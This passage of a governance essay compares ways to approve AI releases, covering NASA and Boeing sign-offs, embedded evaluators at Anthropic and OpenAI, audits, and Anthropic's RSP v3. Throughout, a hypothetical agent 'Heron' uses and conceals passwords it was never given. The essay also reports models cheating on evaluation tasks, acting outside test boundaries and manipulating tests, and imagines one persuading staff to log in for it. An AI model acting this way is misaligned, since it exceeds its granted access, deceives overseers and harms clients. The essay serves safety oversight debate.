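OpenAI has adopted only part of this. In its original post, OpenAI presents "initial guidelines" and says it is still working on a framework to codify them. According to both Chinese reports, the company had begun to put the recommendations into practice. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Safety cases therefore exist in some form, but the three vetoes are best understood as a guideline that OpenAI says it is carrying out, not yet a settled rule.

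The vetoes also would not apply to Heron's release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release a model, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The head of safety could therefore stop OpenAI from training a model further but could not veto the release of the existing version.

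### NASA after Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during the launch. Engineers who suspected damage asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had left the engineers having to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that it is safe. Safety staff had attended the meetings but did not provide an independent challenge, and their work depended on funding from the programme they were checking.

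The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements, decide on every request to waive them, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up an authority along these lines and by 2006 had divided it into engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Defenders of separate owners would divide alignment from security in a similar way.

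That summer, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers redesigned parts of the fuel tank that might still shed foam. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They wrote their objections on the certificate of flight readiness but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

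Most risky launches succeed, so the safe return does not show that Griffin was right. The episode shows that NASA's safety owners did not have the final say, even after Columbia. They could object independently and on the record, and the procedure required the administrator to accept the risk in his own name. This gave them less power than Heron's safety team would have if its signature were compulsory, but it fixed the specific failure of 2003, when safety staff were present but contributed nothing.

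### Boeing's certification staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. Boeing paid its authorised representatives, who signed for the FAA. They worked on certifying the 737 MAX, whose new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

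The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the certification and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. Its evidence included a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated at the wrong time, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the authorised representatives knew about the result but did not tell the FAA.

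The committee also obtained a survey that Boeing had conducted among its representatives in 2016, while the MAX was going through certification. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured only the perceptions of people who chose to answer, so it can't establish that pressure changed any particular approval. But it is strong evidence against the idea that requiring a signature ensures that approvers voice their doubts. An approver who is afraid to speak up can sign and keep those doubts private, which makes the file look better than if nobody had signed.

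Who selects the approvers seems to matter a great deal. The FAA used to choose the engineers who could sign on its behalf, and it dealt with them directly. From 2009, Boeing's own certification unit chose and managed them. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve new appointments and made it unlawful for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with the engineers' work.

NASA's investigators wanted headquarters to pay the technical authority so that the shuttle programme could not withhold its funding. An AI company has no equivalent headquarters outside the business. Its safety owner is on the same payroll as the product team and often holds shares that gain value when a release goes well. The nearest substitute is a rule that only the board may appoint the safety owner, set their pay or dismiss them. Without protection like this, Heron's alignment owner is in much the same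 position as Boeing's representatives, but has no regulator to report to.

### Who checks the safety owner?

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management into "three lines of defence". The teams whose work creates a risk also manage it from day to day. Risk and compliance specialists help them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and they report to the board so that managers cannot suppress the findings. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied this model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He argued that it could expose gaps in a company's risk coverage and help the board oversee managers.

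Compulsory approval fits awkwardly with the usual form of this risk-management model, in which the product team owns the risk and specialists challenge how the team handles it. If Heron's safety team has to sign, it becomes one of the decision-makers and will be reluctant to find out later that it was wrong. The company could keep the signature and have an internal auditor examine the safety team's approvals along with everyone else's work. The auditor could check, for example, whether the alignment owner saw the raw transcripts or only a summary.

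In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett adds that auditors can give whistleblowers someone to approach outside the chain of command. He acknowledges that audits are costly and slow things down, that there is little empirical evidence for their benefits, and that they depend on auditors who are able and willing to find faults. Such auditors are especially hard to find for alignment, because most people who could judge the tests are already designing them.

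AI companies have published very little about either role. In a December 2025 study of twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 practices. A company scored 0 if its framework did not mention a practice, 25 if it covered the practice partially with few details, and 75 if it covered the practice substantially with minor gaps. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance practices first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

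Only four of the twelve companies scored above 0 for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was 0. Anthropic scored 75, and Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25 each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Anthropic's officer covers risk as a whole, so a high score does not mean that a company has separate owners for alignment, misuse and security. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0 on internal audit.

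The scores are useful mainly as a measure of what companies are willing to promise. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company with a strong safety owner but little detail in its framework would score badly. They scored whether a practice was present rather than how good it was. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not version 3. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework, which came second on governance with 38 per cent, behind Anthropic's 49.

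### When everyone has signed

People who want an executive to decide object that shared signatures dilute responsibility, because everyone can blame someone else. Requiring the alignment owner, the safeguards owner, the security owner and the chief executive all to sign may also weaken the check, because each may read the file a little less carefully knowing that the others are reading it too.

Suppose one careful reader would catch a fatal flaw in Heron's file 60 per cent of the time. Three equally careful readers, working independently, would all miss it only about 6 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). If they read less carefully because others are also checking, the advantage shrinks, but they would do worse than the single careful reader only if each one's chance of catching the flaw fell below about 26 per cent.

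The calculation holds only if the readers are independent. If all three rely on the same two-page summary, and it leaves out the passwords that Heron concealed, they will probably all miss the same thing, and the extra signatures will add little except reassurance. Extra vetoes also block good releases. If three people each independently refuse a sound model one time in ten, they will hold up about 27 per cent of sound models.

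A veto can also affect who gets the job, because a chief executive has a reason to appoint somebody agreeable if the head of safety can block a launch. If the person appointed is too timid ever to refuse, a sharp adviser who has to persuade people may do more good. This is another reason to let the board make the appointment.

Responsibility is diluted most when several people sign the same vague statement that a model is safe. NASA avoids this by having different people vouch for different things. Under its current rules, when a danger to human life remains, the technical authorities must agree that it is acceptable on the technical merits, and the manager in charge must formally accept it. Heron's developer could copy this fairly easily. The alignment owner would sign for the agent's behaviour in the tests, the safeguards owner for the filter, and the chief executive would accept any remaining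 risk.

NASA also requires consent from the people who will bear the risk, such as the astronauts, or from someone who speaks for them. Heron's developer has nobody to ask for that consent, because the clients whose files the agent will handle don't work for the company, and most of them will never know that its release needed approval.

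## The view that someone outside the company must certify

Heron's clients have no say in its release, and everyone who does works for the company that wants to sell it. Even if only the board can dismiss the safety owner, her salary still depends on the company having something to sell. People can want an outside certifier without thinking she is dishonest, just as diners can like a cook and still not trust the restaurant to inspect its own kitchen.

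A more practical argument would also hold even if every insider were impartial. A developer can't publish much of its evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The public therefore has to trust the company's summary. An outsider who has read all the evidence can at least tell the public whether that summary is fair.

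An outsider can still let the clients down. She might see only what the product team chooses to show her, have no right to publish what she finds, or publish a damning report that doesn't stop Heron from shipping. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, are a recent attempt to fix the first two problems. The third comes up more directly with auditors and governments.

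### From borrowed models to a desk in the building

Outside testing has usually meant giving specialists access to a model before its launch. In the Future of Life Institute's (2025) survey of developers, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI made the final decision about what to report in its system card.

An outside evaluator's findings can depend heavily on how much the evaluator sees. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An evaluator who saw only the scores would have reported the higher estimate.

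After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI. They spent six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

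Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay on 12 September that leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

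### What METR got at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving the AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

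METR doesn't need permission to publish. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then describe the kind of information it removed and say whether it agrees with the decision. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is so far the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results. Anthropic also plans a middle tier of evaluators, who will see more than SecureBio and won't need permission to publish.

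The first big publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came three weeks later. It examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, not whether a particular model was fit for release. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers.

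For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the October news reports. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it. That is better than having to trust Anthropic's. However, METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that is the kind of evidence readers would most want to see.

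The terms that the two news outlets describe cover access and publication. They don't include a right to refuse a release.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI named Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR as its assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

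Apollo outlines its work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce sets out its terms in more detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of the other two.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control in training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
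| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | METR sets its priorities within that run; OpenAI has not yet agreed the scope of a second, broader study of its monitoring |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
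| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

The subjects Apollo will assess are much closer to an alignment sign-off than those METR covered in its first report at Anthropic. They include the claims that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. An alignment owner would want to know whether both claims are true before signing for Heron.

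The publication rules are more restrictive. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (which OpenAI calls attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer at Heron's developer mentions to the evaluator over lunch that somebody switched off the agent's monitor for a week in March. Under this rule, the evaluator would have to find the gap in the logs or ask the company to confirm it. If the company refused, she could say so publicly and explain how the refusal limited her conclusions. Few companies would want that published, which gives her some leverage, but she also has to know which logs to ask for.

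Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to OpenAI's redactions. The most awkward restriction covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from such a model, so Transluce could not tell the public if it found a similar problem.

The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings without redactions, and Transluce can take a dispute about access directly to the committee. Reporting to the committee may matter more than anything Transluce publishes, because the committee has acted on releases before. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI. The committee has so far depended on what OpenAI's staff choose to report, and Transluce's findings would give it something to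 compare with their account.

### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Transluce responds that, in its own part of the programme, its access "is not comparable". OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the company's approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This rule may discourage engineers from disclosing uncomfortable information.

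OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety employees, all of whom regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. thezvi reports that the stated reason for the dismissals was that the employees had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. The dismissals may have been justified, but they are unlikely to encourage anyone to speak frankly with an evaluator.

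OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's description of the access, which covers source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. This is far more access than testers had for o3.

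Altman still promised something else. An employee can come across unplanned conversations, which is often how people learn about problems. The narrow scope is easier to defend, since six people may learn more in four months with a precise question than with an employee's access and no plan. But as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers the important question of whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

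### Auditors and their rulebook

An auditor checks whether a company follows its own rules. An evaluator at Heron's developer might spend a month finding out why the agent conceals passwords, whereas an auditor would look up the company's rule, count the violations in the test records, and report that the agent failed. She could do this without being an expert on alignment, but she would have little to say if the rule were bad.

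The main promise of audits so far is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that this voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In Anthropic's summary, the companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", which allows evaluators in place of auditors. OpenAI says its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, so it can make progress on the pledge without anyone auditing its compliance with its own framework.

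The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times also quotes Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, as saying that independent audits would remain a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" measure until companies defined and published their commitments. If Heron's developer wrote only that its agents should be "appropriately trustworthy", an auditor could pass almost anything.

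Legislators have tried to strengthen outside auditing. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, also in its 2025 form, would have the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and the developer of a certified model would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would give Heron's developer a reason to seek a certificate, though the bill would not ban agents that lack one. The developer would also have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, so the attorney general would have to be willing to remove a certifier that approved every model.

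Somebody also has to write the standard. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, objected to Amodei's essay because "a handful of the most powerful labs" in one country would agree on the rules for everybody else. Gomez has an interest in the matter because he runs a smaller competitor, but his objection is sound. It applies equally to the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. These companies know more about frontier models than almost anyone, but they would also have to meet the standard. Their body could reasonably propose how to test an agent for concealment, but it should not decide how much concealment the public has to accept.

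### When the government said no

Governments have for some time tested models under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign such agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, according to its account in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CAISI's testing found security flaws in an OpenAI product. Under these agreements, the company still decides whether to release a model.

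The Trump administration went further in June 2026, when the president signed an executive order setting up a nominally voluntary and at least partly classified testing programme for frontier models. Soon afterwards the administration revoked public access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's latest model, because of security fears. OpenAI then appeared to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

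This account comes from Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer who worked on the administration's AI strategy. The essay opens with a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views. When the president signed the order, the essay's author argued that it would amount to compulsory licensing, and later thought these two cases proved the point.

This case is an example of an outsider with real power. No embedded evaluator has taken a model away from the public. But according to Hyperdimensional, neither the companies nor the officials knew what a company had to do to get permission. The government was reportedly working on a standard, but the author could not say when it would be ready or whether the public would be allowed to read it. Until then, he expected the government to refuse every request for a general release.

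That prediction seems to have been too pessimistic. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Officials had either found a standard by then or approved the release without one. Customers can conclude that the model passed a test only if officials applied one. If the company simply won an argument in Washington, customers have learned nothing about the model. The same doubt applies to GPT-5.6, because a limit without a published condition can be lifted for any reason.

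The administration's worry was also about dangerous capability, so Heron could have passed with all six violations on its record.

Hyperdimensional's larger complaint is that each week of delay is expensive, because a developer recovers a significant part of what it spent on a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. It adds that nobody would build data centres worth $100 billion to serve a hundred approved companies. Hyperdimensional also argues that developers learn how to make safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use their models, which a ban prevents.

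The argument about learning from release is stronger for misuse than for alignment. Anthropic can't easily anticipate all the ways strangers will try to get around a filter. But a developer can learn quite a lot about whether an agent stays within its task by having its own staff use it under close monitoring before any customer does. Much of the delay from outside certification comes from starting late and having no deadline. An embedded evaluator who has followed a model since training would already be familiar with it when the company wants to launch, and a rule could give her, say, three weeks to object with reasons.

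### Who is qualified, and who pays?

A certifier of alignment would need to know what counts as passing, and nobody has settled that. OpenAI's playbook gives detailed advice on how outsiders should test capabilities and safeguards, but says in a footnote that it does not try to resolve how they should evaluate misalignment. This is a good reason not to ask an outsider to certify that Heron is aligned. She could instead certify that the company ran the test it had promised, that Heron broke the rule six times, and that nobody removed inconvenient transcripts before the count. She would not need a theory of alignment to do this, and a chief executive would find it hard to dispute the results.

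Even this arrangement may have too few people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI developer. Anthropic compares this to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR's six people will have to read an employee's share of documents while designing their own tests, so they will leave some documents unread.

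John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. The two views don't really conflict. A small team can't read everything, but it doesn't have to if the company can't predict what it will read. A taxpayer keeps all her receipts because she doesn't know which ones an inspector will ask for. This works only if the outsider chooses what to read. METR may be able to browse this way at Anthropic, but Transluce has to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material, which tells the company where it intends to look.

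The more familiar worry is money, since a certifier paid by the developer would be in much the same position as Boeing's representatives. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing power and provides devices and a workspace. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. thezvi thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

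An evaluator that refuses a fee can still depend on the developer for access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the developer. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details. A regulator could assign evaluators to companies and pay them from an industry-wide levy, so that no developer could reward a favourable report or punish a critical one. The evaluators would still need the developer's cooperation.

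Outside testing carries some danger. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which a model acted outside the boundaries of the test. A certifier who lowers a model's safeguards for a test on a poorly isolated network could cause the kind of accident that certification is meant to prevent, so certifiers may need to meet a security standard before they are allowed to test models.

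### How to tell whether a certifier changes anything

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without Apollo Research having vouched for it. Apollo's *Scheming research*, a list of its past assessments, records that Apollo examined the model's alignment risks and "declined to provide any formal assessment". This was not necessarily an objection, since an assessor may lack the time or evidence to reach a verdict. But if outside certification had been compulsory, the lack of a sign-off would have held back the release.

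So far the outsiders have mostly changed what people know. Nobody can tell whether they also change releases unless a company writes down its release plan before reading their findings. Heron's developer might record on Monday that it intends to launch on Thursday with full access to stored passwords. If the evaluator reports on Tuesday and the agent ships three weeks later without that access, anyone can compare the plan with the release and see what she achieved. If the company writes its plan after reading her report, it can claim that it had already meant to wait.

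Transluce's follow-up in 2027 could supply some of this. OpenAI has said it will include information on how alignment test results inform release decisions. Transluce could then look for cases where a bad result led to a delay, a restriction or more training, and cases where it led to no action.

A certifier who approves every model is harder to judge, because the models may all have been sound. The company's board could test her by putting a known fault in a file, such as transcripts in which Heron hides a password, without telling her or the product team. If she signs, the board learns that she can approve a faulty file, which a hundred real releases might not have revealed.

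## The view that alignment should not have fixed gates

An outside certifier can check Heron's violations against the developer's own limit, but the check is only as useful as the limit. Some people who work on AI safety think nobody yet knows how to set a good limit for alignment. They want the developer to study each model closely, publish what it finds and decide whether to release the model based on all the evidence, not a preset score. Anthropic moved a long way towards this position in February 2026, and OpenAI has adopted parts of it.

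People who hold this view object to a company committing by itself, years ahead, to a numerical threshold that may turn out to be wrong. They don't necessarily take alignment less seriously than those who want a hard gate, and some would welcome binding rules that applied to every developer.

### How a fixed limit goes wrong

Heron's developer allows one violation in 500 staged tasks. Suppose it set that limit two years ago, when its agents worked for about ten minutes at a time. An agent that only just met the limit would have broken the rule about once in 83 hours of work. Heron's successor takes on eight-hour jobs and commits two violations in 500 of them, or one in 2,000 hours. It fails the test even though it commits violations about 24 times less often per hour than the old agent.

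The same limit can let a worse model through. It counts only the use of passwords that nobody gave the agent, and a later model might never use one but persuade an employee to log in on its behalf. That model would get a perfect score, because the people who wrote the rule had never seen an agent that could do this.

A severe penalty for failing can also distort the evidence. If a second violation means that the company must withhold its main product, everyone who reads the transcripts has a reason to decide that the second one doesn't count. Staff can be more candid if the number of violations only goes into a report. But a bad number in a public report can also reduce sales, so some of the temptation remains. A number that never blocks a release also may not get much attention.

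The last argument is that delaying a careful developer's model helps less careful competitors. Suppose Heron's developer holds the agent back for six months while a less careful company sells a similar one called Kite. Heron's clients buy Kite instead, so offices use as many agents as they would have otherwise, but worse ones. The careful developer loses the income that paid for its safety research, and legislators have less reason to listen to it.

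### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic has made the argument about competitors part of its official reasoning. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, describes the company's earlier commitment to safeguards that would bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have had to pause until they were. The pledge was less rigid than it sounded, because Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors ignored similar limits.

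Anthropic now keeps two lists. One contains what it plans to do whatever other companies do, and the other what it thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. It says that it cannot commit to the industry list by itself. The entries most relevant to alignment concern two kinds of model:

| Kind of model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
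|---|---|---|
| One that people rely on heavily, with wide access and enough skill to carry out serious sabotage | Describe the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring, and the overall risk, in regular reports | A strong argument that the model will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| One that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Systematic alignment assessments, central logs of all critical development work, and outside review of the published findings | A strong argument that the model has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own |

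Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to make an affirmative case about misalignment once a model could do a junior researcher's job. Version 3.0 puts the call for a strong argument in its recommendations for all AI developers. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard on sabotage but does not guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. For models that automate research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk.

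Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each party would gain if all held back but loses by holding back alone. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's other reason is that, given the state of the science, it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore asks developers to argue that a model is safe, and admits that they may disagree about what makes a good argument. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to judge whether each developer's argument is adequate, possibly under national regulation.

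Critics reply that a promise to stop matters most when a developer has a lot to lose by stopping, which is probably when competitors are close behind. Every developer can name a competitor it considers less careful. If each treats that as a reason to continue, none will stop, including those that would have preferred to.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes a more favourable view. It concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. It adds that the net effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

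Honesty is a good reason to withdraw a promise that nobody intends to keep, since outsiders may be relying on it. But Anthropic could have replaced its open-ended pledge with a pledge to pause for a short, fixed period. Such a pause would have reduced its lead without losing it its place in the industry. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks without having promised any such delay.

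### Risk Reports and Roadmaps

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic offers to the public at the time, whereas a system card usually describes one new model. The report also covers internal models that could add significant risk, including any that do large-scale research without human involvement. Anthropic has to explain how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards relate to one another, and whether the benefits justify the risk.

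If Heron's developer published such a report, readers would see the six violations, the four concealed passwords and the company's reasons for trusting its monitoring, rather than just the word "passed". An engineer who knew of a gap in the monitoring would also have a reason to fix it before somebody had to describe it in public.

However, the reports come out on a regular schedule rather than at each launch, so Heron might have been in use for months before a report described its violations. Anyone who wanted to stop the release would need some other power, such as the vetoes in Anthropic's governance rules. Anthropic also limits the policy to catastrophic risks, so it might not cover an office agent that takes passwords unless the developer's own staff relied on the agent for sensitive work.

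thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says he very much appreciates the risk reports he has seen from Anthropic and OpenAI. They often contain things that are embarrassing for the companies or very alarming, so the staff who write them are evidently doing more than advertising. But he doesn't know how anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. A developer can describe every safeguard at length and barely mention the one that failed.

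Outside reviewers could catch some of this. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. This is an improvement on letting managers choose their own reviewers, because the Trust's members have no financial stake in the company, but the reviewers still can't block a release.

The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The board, the Trust and all full-time employees can read it, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress openly. It also says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it has failed to reach it. Anthropic hopes people will work harder towards a difficult but achievable goal than towards an unreachable ideal.

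In April Anthropic reported that it had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than making it work, and Anthropic sensibly replaced the first goal with more detailed ones. Neither goal was a condition that a model could fail. A Roadmap may help get useful safety work done sooner, but nobody can use it to decide whether to release Heron on Thursday.

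Both documents survived the revisions that followed. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, still has a section on each.

### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI has kept fixed requirements for dangerous capabilities, but the marginal-risk clause of its Preparedness Framework lets it relax them if a competitor releases a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, stay more protective than the competitor, and share information showing that it is more protective.

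Anthropic has adopted some extra commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are keeping to the same standard. OpenAI's requirement, by contrast, applies until OpenAI confirms that a competitor is careless. Companies rarely know much about each other's safeguards, so in many cases neither will be able to tell how careful its competitors are. OpenAI's requirement would then still apply and Anthropic's extra commitments would not, so OpenAI's clause is stricter in this respect.

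Critics can still object that OpenAI's rule lets competition weaken its safeguards. The duty to remain more protective than a competitor is weak if the competitor does almost nothing. If Kite has no monitoring, Heron's developer could check one session in a hundred and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is much stronger, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it.

A competitor's carelessness can also affect a decision without a formal change to the requirements. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not separately require itself to announce how much this risk affected the decision.

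Marginal-risk reasoning suits misuse much better than alignment. Suppose 100 fraudsters want an AI agent's help, and one agent, Kite, helps all of them. If another agent, Heron, refuses, they can use Kite, so Heron's filter prevents few frauds and removing it may add few. Suppose instead that Kite and Heron each have 1,000 clients, and that each agent, without being asked, leaks files from one client in 100. Kite causes ten leaks and Heron causes another ten, which are just as harmful as they would be if Kite leaked nothing.

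The argument about competitors is stronger if clients would switch. If Kite leaked files at three clients in 100, and all of Heron's clients bought Kite because Heron was late, they would suffer 30 leaks instead of ten. That is a good reason to release Heron with its safeguards in place, but a poor reason to weaken them, because every additional leak would then happen to Heron's own clients. If OpenAI applied its condition about overall risk honestly, it could seldom relax a safeguard against misalignment.

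### Steering by a north star

OpenAI took a softer position on safety cases in September, calling full ones for frontier training an "aspirational north star". Anthropic also uses "north star" for its recommendations to the industry. The phrase suits a standard that nobody can yet meet. If a company required a complete proof of alignment now, its staff would either stop work or, more probably, write something that looked like a proof. An executive might then trust it more than they should.

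If alignment is a goal with no deadline or minimum standard, a company can work towards it indefinitely, and nobody has a reason to refuse to sign off. Heron's product team could say each quarter, perhaps truthfully, that its safety case was improving while the agent continued to hide passwords.

Developers can already produce much of a safety case, though. They can count violations, state which safeguard their argument depends on, and have a colleague write the case against release. OpenAI's guidelines for training already include the written dissent and three people with a veto. A company could reasonably require these parts now and reserve the word "aspirational" for the parts nobody knows how to do.

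### Anthropic's six-week delay

The best evidence that a company can show restraint without a binding rule is Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model, which Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

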